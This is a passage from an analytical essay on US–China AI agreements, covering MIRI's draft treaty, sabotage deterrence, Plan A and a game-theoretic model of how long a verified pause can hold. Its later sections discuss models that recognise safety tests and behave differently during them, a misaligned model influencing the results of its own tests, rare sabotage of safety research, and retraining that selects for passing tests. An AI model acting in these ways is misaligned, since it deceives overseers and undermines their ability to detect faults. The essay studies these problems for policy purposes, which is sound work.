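| 3 | 27 | 27 days | 4,096 | 4 hours |

Lowering the limit on training would solve only part of the problem, because inspectors would also have to find smaller and smaller clusters. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, after three years a single H100 could do more than 16 could when the treaty began. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and think it would be wrong to try.

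The treaty addresses algorithmic progress mainly through its ban on research, which is meant to slow that progress. It also provides for tests of the models that developers train legally. If these models became more capable without using more compute, the technical body would know that algorithms were still improving and could tighten the limits. The list of approved methods would slow the spread of any new discovery.

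The limit itself might slow algorithmic progress, since developers often test new algorithms with large experiments that the treaty would prevent. The historical rate may therefore be too high for a world under the treaty. But even if the research ban worked well and reduced the annual gain to 1.2-fold, effective compute would grow only 1.7-fold in three years but 38-fold in 20, so a fixed limit would not stay safe for decades.

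Baker and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same trend. They think violations at a fixed level of compute or capability probably cannot be prevented indefinitely, and they see verification as a way to gain time. Governments could closely watch the most advanced systems and use them to prepare defences before others could build something similar. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, will always take fewer resources to carry out than to defend against. Failed defences would be a strong argument for a longer halt, but they would not make the limit easier to enforce.

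The treaty also assumes that existing AI systems cannot do much of the research needed to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues thought this was true in August 2025, but warned that if it changed, inspectors would have to monitor how people use finished models as well as how they train new ones. By September 2026 Amodei was reporting that AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. A treaty signed now would probably need those more intrusive controls from the start.

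### What the parties would give up

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would have major drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, possibly for decades, and AI companies and their investors would lose money. The United States would surrender its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could misuse the treaty's powers to monitor data centres and researchers.

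They answer most of these points by comparing the treaty with a race. They argue that a halt creates less danger of authoritarian rule than superintelligence, which might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away or impossible would be accepting more surveillance to prevent a danger that might never arrive.

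Giving up its lead would be a heavy sacrifice for the United States, but it makes the treaty more attractive to China. China would gain an equal vote on the council and no longer have to fear that an American company would reach superintelligence first. The treaty is therefore a better offer to China than the pause modelled by Roussel and colleagues, after which a distant laggard would probably still lose the race.

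Inspections are harder to make attractive. For larger permitted runs, the technical body would review the training code and data, and could ask for copies of the model. The draft tries to protect secrets by forbidding inspectors to take data away and by allowing less intrusive checks at military sites. But the military exceptions give governments another way to cheat, because they could use a computer centre they called too sensitive to inspect.

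### Whether either power would sign

The treaty would depend on American restraint and Chinese openness, neither of which Chatham House expects. The institute concludes that enforceable agreements are politically "untenable for both countries at present". It adds that countries need a shared assessment of the risks before they can agree, and that enforcement becomes impossible if they constantly dispute compliance. Such disputes would be a serious problem for a treaty that would let one party attack another on "credible evidence".

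Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign, but expect that leaders who understood the danger would find even a 10% chance of human extinction reason enough to stop. In the 2026 version of their paper, they cite a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The statement shows that the idea has supporters, but it doesn't show that Trump or Xi supports it.

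The disagreement is therefore mostly about what could change the governments' minds. Chatham House expects that it will take a crisis. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to fairly quick international cooperation, between enemies in the first case. A draft treaty would be most useful at such a moment, when governments might want to act before their officials had time to work out the details.

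Scher and colleagues also propose a gradual introduction, which they present as one possible path:

- The two leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their governments begin to share information about the risks.
- They open secure lines of communication, exchange confidential lists of data centres and powerful systems each year, and announce large training runs in advance.
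- They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
- The full treaty takes effect.
- Researchers use the time to work on alignment, while governments prepare for unemployment and other disruption.
- If the problems are solved, the world builds superintelligence under joint supervision.

The two governments agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, which is a small part of the second step. They have not announced any exchange of data-centre locations or any warnings of training runs.

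Going step by step limits how much one state can lose if the other cheats. If China submitted a false list of data centres in the second step, the United States would not yet have stopped training its own models. An accurate list would make each side more confident that the other would honour a larger promise. But every year of preparation brings more chips and better algorithms. By the time the two governments trusted each other enough to sign, the limits in the draft might be too high and the clusters too small to find.

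### Sabotage instead of consent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang, describes a form of restraint that needs no treaty. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate others through AI would have to expect them to sabotage its project, for example by hacking its training runs or, if that failed, by bombing its data centres. The paper argues that this threat already exists, because a large AI project is hard to hide and easy to damage.

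Sabotage makes racing less attractive by reducing its chance of success. If racing alone is worth 5 to a state, joint restraint is worth 3 and a sabotaged project is worth nothing, the state does better with joint restraint once its rivals have more than a 40% chance of stopping its project. Neither government has to trust the other, admit inspectors or persuade its legislature to approve a treaty, so this approach avoids most of Chatham House's objections.

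But without agreed limits, each state has to guess which projects its rival will tolerate. A government might attack a data centre because it mistook a commercial model for an attempt at superintelligence, or fail to act because it learned of a dangerous project too late. Fear of sabotage could also lead states to hide their chips underground or spread them over many sites. Better algorithms would make hiding easier by allowing smaller clusters, which are harder to find and destroy. The threat of sabotage may deter an obvious attempt at dominance, but it offers much less protection against a series of ordinary commercial models, any of which could be misaligned.

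The MIRI treaty relies on the same threat as a last resort, but it specifies in advance what would provoke an attack and gives states other ways to respond first. Its register of chip clusters would make sabotage easier by showing each side where to strike, so a government might refuse to provide the register. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar danger. However, both had enough weapons to retaliate after an attack, while a country that lost its largest data centres might have no comparable way to recover its place in AI.

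## Plan A: a verified pause between two powers, and how long it could last

MIRI wants its treaty to hold for decades, whereas Plan A has an end date. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and use the extra time to learn how to align it. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, and it assumes that the American government makes good decisions while China and everyone else act in their own interests.

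| Date | What the two countries do |
|---|---|
| 2029 | Sign an agreement, declare their computing power and stop new training runs for a time |
| Early 2030s | Resume training in audited data centres, under a ceiling on capability that they raise together |
| 2035 | Pause at the level of top human experts |
| 2040 | Restart, if they are confident that they can align more capable systems |

### The reasons for each step

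The plan starts with chips because the two countries can count them without trusting each other. Inspectors would track new and existing chips much as they would under MIRI's treaty. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the project expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips this way. Each country would then move its chips to licensed data centres that the other could audit. Engineers would need one to two years to prepare the monitoring equipment.

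As with MIRI's treaty, China would gain from an agreement because it is well behind when the two countries sign, which makes the deal harder to sell in Washington. *A short summary of AI 2040* predicts strong opposition from the leading American AI companies, which would otherwise accumulate much of the power. The scenario overcomes this opposition by assuming a wise president.

Once training resumes, companies would have to publish their algorithms and let the other country examine their models. Each government could see which methods the other was using and ask for a ban on any that looked dangerous. Companies would also have less reason to look for new algorithms if they could not keep them secret. The weights of the most capable models would stay secret, since a hidden project could use them to skip years of work, and anyone who had them could remove the models' safeguards.

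The two countries would pause once AI systems match top human experts, because systems at that level could do useful alignment research but would still be weak enough to contain. They would work inside heavily guarded data centres, where people and other AI systems would monitor them. Astral Codex Ten concedes that these precautions would fail against a superintelligence, which is why the two countries would not build one yet.

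The project considered a much longer halt, which it calls Plan S, and thinks it might be better. Its main worry is that a treaty would not last. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted about thirty years, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two. If a treaty collapsed after decades of delay, the race could resume under worse conditions. China might also hide the 1.5% of its chips that inspectors had missed. The project estimates that a secret effort using those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would make dangerous systems cheaper to train. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can delay superintelligence but cannot prevent it.

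Plan A also requires less sacrifice than MIRI's treaty. Countries would keep using increasingly capable systems through the early 2030s. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario in which the economy grows so fast that by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work, and everyone receives a dividend from the proceeds. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor. If this abundance arrived, both governments would gain more from joint restraint, so each would be less tempted to cheat.

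### When a pause is worth keeping

Either country could use a five-year pause to advance in secret. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model of how long such a pause can hold. In the model, one country leads the other by six months. Each values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at another 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

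Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. A breakout the rival doesn't respond to is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, a country that learns of a breakout in time can restart its own programme, for a payoff of 1.0 instead of the 0.6 it would get by continuing to wait. The cheater then also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

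The first condition for a lasting pause is that monitoring must be frequent enough to deter a breakout. If the chance of being caught in time is 32%, cheating is worth about 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or 2.5, which is no better than cooperating. Let m be the average number of findings per month once a country starts cheating, and w the response window in months. The chance of at least one finding within the window is 1 − e^(−m × w), which reaches 32% when

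m = 0.383 / w

The number 0.383 is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0). At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so the minimum is 0.383 / 12, or about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout.

The monitoring rate also has a maximum, because monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race. Neither country will therefore accept more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The minimum rate stays below this maximum as long as the response window is at least 6.9 months.

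Deterrence in this sense is weak protection. At the minimum rate, a country that tried a breakout anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for. The pause is therefore safe only if both governments judge the odds correctly. A leader who overestimated his ability to hide a project might try a breakout, and would probably succeed.

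### How new chips shorten the response window

During the pause, neither country trains more capable systems, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which quadruples it in a year. Quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so a secret project launched a year into the pause could do research twice as fast as one launched at the start.

The follower also learns from the leader's published and leaked methods. This closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first. The effect shrinks as the gap narrows, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Extra chips speed up the slow last stretch.

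| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Minimum findings per month | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After two years, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would leave each country with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it expects from a race, so neither would accept it. The monitoring needed reaches the most that either country would accept at month 18.9, and the agreement can no longer hold after that.

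The capability gap is the same at month 24 as on the first day, so a government that judged its safety by comparing its best models with its rival's would have no warning that its time to respond had halved.

### What moves the deadline

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---:|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
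| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation less dangerous. In Gan's simulation, a follower that did as much safety research as the leader would cut the risk of a three-year pause by 32%. That would lower the game's 10% risk to 6.8% and raise the value of cooperation to about 2.6. A breakout then becomes less tempting, and both countries will pay more to prevent one. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety work adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

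Cheaper monitoring gives the largest extension in the table, and the figure of 31.8 months slightly understates it. The example assumes a 36-month pause, so by month 31.8 a follower no longer has time to catch up before the leader restarts anyway. In a longer pause at the same cost, the limit would be about month 37 under Gan's equations.

In the last row of the table, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Plan A would move China towards that position. Tom Davidson points out in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that China's computing power would rise from a tenth of America's before the deal to more than half by 2040, and that public algorithms would remove most of the remaining gap. The terms that make the agreement attractive to China therefore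 give the United States less time to respond to a breakout.

Equally capable countries have no gap to close, so how long a pause between them can hold depends on how large a secret lead must be to decide the contest. The pause can hold until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is decisive, but if a six-month lead is enough, it cannot hold at all at the assumed cost of monitoring.

### How much danger a pause removes

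Gan also simulates the risk of catastrophe on the way from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If both countries race, the risk is 80%. A 12-month mutual pause lowers it to 27%.

The reduction comes from safety research, which makes every later system less dangerous. A year of research at the normal rate cuts the monthly danger at a given level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. A leader that paused alone for 12 months would get nearly the same benefit, with a risk of 29%, but the follower would have caught up by then. The advantage of an agreement is that the leader can wait longer without being overtaken.

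For a 24-month pause, the simulated risk is 7% if the danger ends everywhere when the first country reaches the final level, for example because that country uses its system to stop anyone else from causing a catastrophe. The risk is 79% if the second country carries on until it reaches the same level itself. In the simulation, the second country learns about safety half as fast as the first, so after two years its monthly danger has fallen only to about 36%.

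If both countries carry on to the end, the pause lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, from 99% in a race to 79%. The 80% figure for a race is not comparable, because it does not assume that both carry on. Most of the danger remains even with the pause, and it comes from the less careful country, so sharing safety methods may matter as much as the length of the pause. When both countries carry on after the leader has paused alone, the risk is 94%, but it falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

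The lower figure also depends on a use of power that other countries might resist. To end the danger abroad, a state would have to shut down or control its rival's AI programme. If either China or the United States expected the other to do that when the pause ended, it would have a strong reason to try to finish first.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. Several other inputs come from the AI Futures Project, including the follower's lag and the 75% risk of catastrophe for a leader racing at full speed. The results therefore show what follows from the project's view of AI and do not independently support it. They also come from a single paper that has not been peer-reviewed. Gan used the AI model Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, then checked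 the output himself.

The general pattern is more reliable than any specific date. If reaching the final level takes 36 months instead of 18, the deadline moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1. But it moves a great deal when the risks change. The game assumes a 40% risk for a race, while the simulation gives 80%. At 80%, a leader that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research makes the threat credible after six months, and the pause can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At 28%, cooperation adds so little benefit that the pause fails almost immediately.

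A breakout may also be less valuable than the game assumes. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader still reaches the final level first after restarting. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example to win a war.

Even with affordable monitoring, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so the two governments would still have to persuade each other to start.

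The assumed cost of monitoring deserves the most suspicion because it largely determines the deadline. A system that detects a breakout within a month on average is assumed to cost 27, more than five times the combined value of surviving and having sole control of advanced AI. Inspectors and sensors would surely cost a superpower far less. But the assumed cost leaves out the risk of exposing military secrets, so the true cost could be much lower or much higher.

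### What five years would require

With compute doubling every six months, the follower's catch-up time falls to about 3.5 months after three years and to about two months after four years. The last useful moment for a breakout in a five-year pause is around month 59, when catching up would take about five weeks. To deter a breakout at that point, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes.

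The pause would be considerably easier to sustain if compute grew more slowly. Forethought quotes the AI Futures Project's own estimate that the world's stock of compute would grow between about 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034 to 2040, while Gan's model assumes fourfold growth. At 1.6-fold a year, with his other inputs unchanged, the follower would still need about seven months to catch up at the end of the fifth year, just above the critical 6.9 months, so the pause could last. At twofold a year, monitoring would have to cost a little over a fifth less for the pause to last.

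However, Gan's example starts from AI that can automate software engineering, and Plan A pauses at a much more advanced level. The project estimates that, at default speed, AI would go from surpassing top human experts to superintelligence in only two months. If a breakout from the pause would be decisive in two months, inspectors would need to make at least 0.19 findings a month to deter it. That rate means an average wait of about five months for a discovery, which does not sound technically demanding for auditors with permanent access to a data centre. The rate is over three times the maximum in Gan's example only because monitoring there is so expensive.

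According to Gan's equations, a hidden project limited to 1.5% of the follower's research chips would need almost three years to catch a paused leader. If inspectors tracked every new chip, the hidden stock could not grow and the response window would stop shrinking. The greater danger would come from a country that misused its declared data centres, or from a hidden project that stole a frontier model's weights and so caught up immediately. Plan A therefore needs good security for weights at least as much as a complete count of chips.

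Misuse of a declared data centre would require a very fast response, so the plan proposes Mutual Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of China's armed forces, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would run only while they received coded messages from the other country. If one country broke the agreement, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy or seize the data centres.

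In Gan's game this would be a powerful deterrent if governments believed it. If a detected breakout left both countries without data centres and with a payoff of 0, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 32% to 22%, and the pause could hold until about month 31. But the country that discovered the cheating would get 1.0 by racing or 0.6 by doing nothing, so it would never choose 0, and the cheater would know this.

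Forethought expands on the same objection. To stop a cheater from rebuilding, the other country would also have to destroy its chip factories and the robots that could replace them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. It would have to accept the same losses, perhaps within days. Davidson thinks governments would do this only if both remained convinced that a race would probably end in an AI takeover, and a change of president could weaken that conviction. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction automatically. That would remove the hesitation, but governments would have to trust AI with the decision to bomb another country's data centres before they had finished solving alignment.

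Davidson also thinks Plan A makes failure more dangerous. Compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Using the project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, he calculates that an explosion starting in 2040 would be around 600 times faster than without the added compute. One that would have taken a year could take a day. In Gan's model, a ten-thousandfold increase in compute speeds up research only a hundredfold, so the same explosion would take just under four days.

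His alternative is to stop building chips and data centres and let algorithms improve slowly. In Gan's model, the response window stays constant if compute does not grow. But algorithms leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do. More compute may also be the safer way to improve AI, since large models can reason in text that people can read, while more efficient ones may reason in a form nobody can follow. A contributor to the scenario, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, also prefers to restrict compute and thinks this would often gain 15 to 30 years.

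*A short summary of AI 2040* reports that Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts that building more data centres is wise only if moving quickly brings large benefits and both verification and the destruction of compute are reliable. Speed would bring large benefits if, for example, hidden projects were a serious threat. Governments could test the verification methods before allowing the build-up, but they could hardly test whether a future president would destroy most of his own economy. That is a good reason to start with a freeze on chips. If the freeze proved too cautious, governments could build data centres later, but few would agree to demolish those already in use.

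## What these agreements do when misalignment goes undetected

The United States and China could keep every promise in Plan A, count each other's chips for a decade, and still restart in 2040 with a training method that produces misaligned systems, because nobody had found the fault. An agreement changes what the parties are willing to do, but it does not by itself help them detect misalignment. A company that has promised to withhold dangerous systems will still release one that it believes is safe. Similarly, Roussel and colleagues argue that governments respond to perceived rather than actual danger.

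How much this objection matters depends on how many misaligned systems developers would miss, and on whether an agreement would help them miss fewer.

### A worked example

Suppose that a new system has a 20% chance of being misaligned. If it is, the developer has a 60% chance of finding out before release. Under race pressure, it releases the system anyway in half of the cases where it knows about the danger, and it always releases a system it thinks is safe. The numbers are only illustrative. By the risk formula in the opening section, the chance that a misaligned system gets out is

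20% × (40% × 100% + 60% × 50%) = 14%

Eight of those 14 percentage points come from faults nobody noticed, and six from dangers the developer knowingly accepted. The table shows how the total changes with better detection and more restraint.

| Chance of detecting misalignment | Developer releases half of detected cases | Developer releases 10% | Developer releases none |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 14% | 9.2% | 8% |
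| 80% | 12% | 5.6% | 4% |

An agreement that stopped developers from ever releasing a suspect system would still leave a risk of 8%. Better detection alone lowers the risk less, from 14% to 12%, because the developer still releases half of the additional faulty systems it identifies.

The two remedies work better together. Separately, cutting release after detection to 10% saves 4.8 points and raising detection to 80% saves 2, which makes 6.8. Together they save 8.4. A misaligned system stays off the market only if the developer both finds the fault and acts on it, so the two chances multiply. With d for the chance of detection and r for the chance of release after detection, the formula becomes

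risk = 20% × [1 − d × (1 − r)]

The same improvement in detection that lowers risk by 2 points when developers release half of their suspect systems lowers it by 3.6 when they release only a tenth. The benefit of restraint also depends on detection. Cutting the share of suspect systems released from 50% to 10% would lower risk by 6.4 points if developers detected 80% of misaligned systems, but by only 1.6 if they detected 20%.

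Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* divides the ability to handle the alignment problem into three parts. Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely, risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the danger, and capability restraint is the ability to hold development back when necessary. In the example, safety progress corresponds roughly to the 20%, risk evaluation to d, and capability restraint to r. Halving the 20% would halve the risk in every cell of the table. An agreement between rivals is mainly a form of restraint, and it affects the 20% and d only if its terms or the time it provides lead to better research and better tests.

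### What a passed test means

A deployment standard can block a release only for flaws that its tests find. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests had exposed a flaw, and a binding standard could have required the same decision. If the tests had missed the flaw, the standard would have allowed the release.

Passing the tests is still some evidence that a system is sound. In the example, 80 of 100 systems are sound and 20 are misaligned, and the tests miss eight of the misaligned ones. If the tests never reject a sound system, 88 systems pass and eight of them are misaligned. A pass therefore lowers the chance of misalignment from 20% to about 9%. If the tests caught only 20% of misaligned systems, 96 systems would pass and 16 of them, or about 17%, would be misaligned, so a pass would be very weak evidence.

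Tests can become less informative as models improve, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of misalignment, reported in September 2025 that one model's awareness of being tested had risen from 2% to 20.6% in a single training run.

It is also hard to measure how often a model detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes results from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that the model mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models to judge a single interaction, Opus 4.6 recognised a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Tracking only how often the models mentioned tests would have made the problem appear to be shrinking.

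If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. Recognition alone doesn't show misalignment, since a model with good aims may also notice a test. The institute found no case in which Opus 4.6 sabotaged safety research, but cautioned that a model might do so extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that it wouldn't be caught. An international inspector running the same tests would face the same doubt, even with full access and an honest developer.

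### Whether racing shortens the tests

Supporters of an agreement can reply that the race produces some of the undetected risk, because a developer in a hurry tests for less time and misses more. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, in which the company worries about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists less evaluation, earlier release and greater tolerance of uncertainty among the possible effects of competition.

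Reports from 2025 and 2026 support the first half of this reply, that testing has become shorter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving safety testers only days with new models, sometimes less than a week. The company had allowed six months for GPT-4. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing sparks safety concerns* (2025) attributes the account to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. They said testers had discovered some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months. A week-long test would presumably have missed them. Hidden aims could take longer to find than capabilities, or never appear in a test.

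The pressure had not eased by the summer of 2026. Some outside testers were getting days with a model where they used to get weeks, by their own account in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Many also had to share a connection that limited how many questions they could put to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that in about three weeks or less, testers can look for obvious weaknesses but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

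In one well-documented case, the AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days. Apollo Research received one early version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Apollo saw no extreme misalignment, but the model's output referred to being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial new experiments. Those would have taken significant time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model in early February. Extra time might have helped if evaluators had used it to build better tests rather than to run the existing ones for longer.

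Thezvi complains in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that even Anthropic now releases models only a month or two apart and gives outside testers too little time.

Rushing can also make the tests worse. Anthropic says its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that was testing it and to analyse the results, "under time pressure". A misaligned model could use this access to influence the results of its own tests. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6 because it had found no sign of dangerous aims, but that finding came partly from tests the model had helped to run. The company warns that if schedules stay tight, its teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

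It is harder to tell how much of this is due to rivals. City AM links OpenAI's shorter tests to competition with Google, Meta and xAI, but nobody knows how long the company would have tested without them. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies design their own evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible. A company without competitors would still have that motive. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short and access is limited because companies give testers access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. A law that guaranteed access could correct this dependence while the race continued.

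Suppose, in the worked example, that race pressure has lowered detection from 75% to 60%. An agreement that cut the rate of release after detection to 10% would bring the risk down to 9.2%, or to 6.5% if it also restored the lost testing time. The supporters' reply therefore strengthens the case for an agreement considerably, but it does not fully answer the objection, because 5 of the remaining 6.5 percentage points still come from faults that nobody noticed.

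A deal between the United States and China would also not automatically restore testing time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still compete with one another, and each could use the extra time to polish its products rather than test them. An agreement could prevent this by requiring every developer to allow a minimum period for outside tests, well above three weeks. This rule would be easy to verify, since the testers would know when they had received the model.

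### The danger of a shared certificate

A common standard could reduce detection if companies treated it as a substitute for their own checks. In the example, a standard that cuts the rate of release after detection to 10% is still an improvement unless detection falls from 60% to about 33%. A drop that steep could happen if companies stopped using any test but the official one and a model learned to recognise it.

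Repeated testing makes misalignment more likely to go undetected. Anthropic warned on its Alignment Science blog in 2025 that relying on the same tests many times creates a selection pressure that undermines them. A developer whose model fails will usually retrain it and try again. The new version may pass because the fault is gone or because the test no longer detects it.

Say that each round of retraining has an even chance of removing the fault, and that the tests still catch 60% of the misaligned versions that remain. The developer keeps trying until a version passes. If x is the chance that a system which starts out misaligned is still misaligned when it passes, then

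x = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × x

and x is about 57%. With a 20% chance that the first version is misaligned, the overall risk is about 11.4%. It would have been 8% if the developer had abandoned every model that failed once. The developer in this example never knowingly releases a misaligned system and always obeys the standard. A rule that required an explanation of the fault before a second attempt, or a fresh set of tests, would remove some of the extra risk.

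A shared test also means that every developer misses the same faults. Suppose five developers' training methods produce the same hidden fault, and any one test has a 60% chance of finding it. If each developer runs its own independent test, the chance that all five miss the fault is about 1%, and the first to find it can warn the others. If all five rely on one test, the chance that nobody finds it is 40%. The average number of faulty systems that pass testing is the same in both cases, but a warning is much less likely with a shared test.

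Agreements can preserve some variety in testing. They could set a common minimum and still require separate evaluators to use their own methods, some of which developers would not see in advance. They would also need a way to replace tests that no longer work, much as the Montreal Protocol's expert panels allowed its members to tighten their limits. In Plan A, each country may examine the other's models. If each had an independent 60% chance of detecting misalignment, at least one would detect it 84% of the time. With a 10% chance of release after detection, the risk would fall to 4.9%. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because a model that can recognise one country's tests might also recognise the other's.

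The Anthropic post proposes several overlapping safeguards for a similar reason. According to the post, developers could probably set up about half a dozen so that no model could defeat all of them at once, though nobody can guarantee it.

Certificates may also change how people use a system. A hospital or ministry that would have been cautious with an untested model may give a certified one access to its records and networks. In the example, a certified system still has a 9% chance of being misaligned. If people give it more access because it is certified, it will do more damage if it is misaligned.

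### Slower progress and capped computing power

If developers respond to a slowdown by releasing the same system six months later after the same tests, the risk is still 14%. If they use those months to raise the detection rate to 80%, the risk falls to 12%, or to 5.6% if the agreement also makes them more willing to act on what they find.

Gan separates two dangers that a pause affects differently. The danger from training a stronger model "whose properties nobody yet knows" stops when training stops. The danger from using models of a given capability continues through the pause and falls only as safety knowledge grows, so a misaligned model already in use when the pause began would remain a danger until somebody discovered the fault. The two dangers contribute equally to the risk of catastrophe in Gan's full-speed scenario.

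In his model, the benefit of a pause also depends on how much of their computing power developers devote to safety research. If they devote the usual share, 36% of the danger remains after a year's pause. With none, about 60% would remain, and with four times the usual share, 21%. These figures follow from his assumptions about how quickly researchers learn. Nobody has measured whether a year of safety research would improve detection that much, or whether testers would keep pace with models' growing ability to recognise tests.

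Shared research could make the time more productive. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* proposes that competing companies coordinate their safety work. A better test would then benefit every developer, including those that would not have paid for it.

A cap on training compute, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, works even if nobody notices a fault in a model. This matters because, as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. If a cap stopped three quarters of the runs that could produce a dangerous system, the 14% risk would fall to 3.5%, even if detection and restraint did not improve. This is a large advantage over a deployment standard, but people could still use existing models, including any with undetected faults.

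Undetected misalignment can recur when the cap is lifted. A developer that resumed with the same methods and tests would again face a 20% chance of misalignment and would again miss 40% of the cases. By then it would probably have better chips and algorithms, so the resulting system might be more capable than the one the cap had prevented. If researchers had used the halt to halve the chance of misalignment and raise detection to 80%, and developers released 10% of the systems they found to be misaligned, the risk of releasing a misaligned system would fall to 2.8%.

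Under MIRI's draft agreement, the halt lasts until development can proceed safely, so somebody has to decide when that is. A company makes the same sort of judgement before a release, and this one can be wrong for the same reasons. An error would also have wider consequences, because every country would resume at once.

Raising the cap in small steps, with new tests at each one, would limit the damage from a mistaken judgement. Plan A takes this approach with its jointly raised ceiling on capability. The approach works if faults mostly appear early, in forms mild enough to survive, because the steps would then provide evidence that laboratory tests cannot. But Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, at a level where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, a long series of successful steps would give false confidence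 that the last one is safe.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

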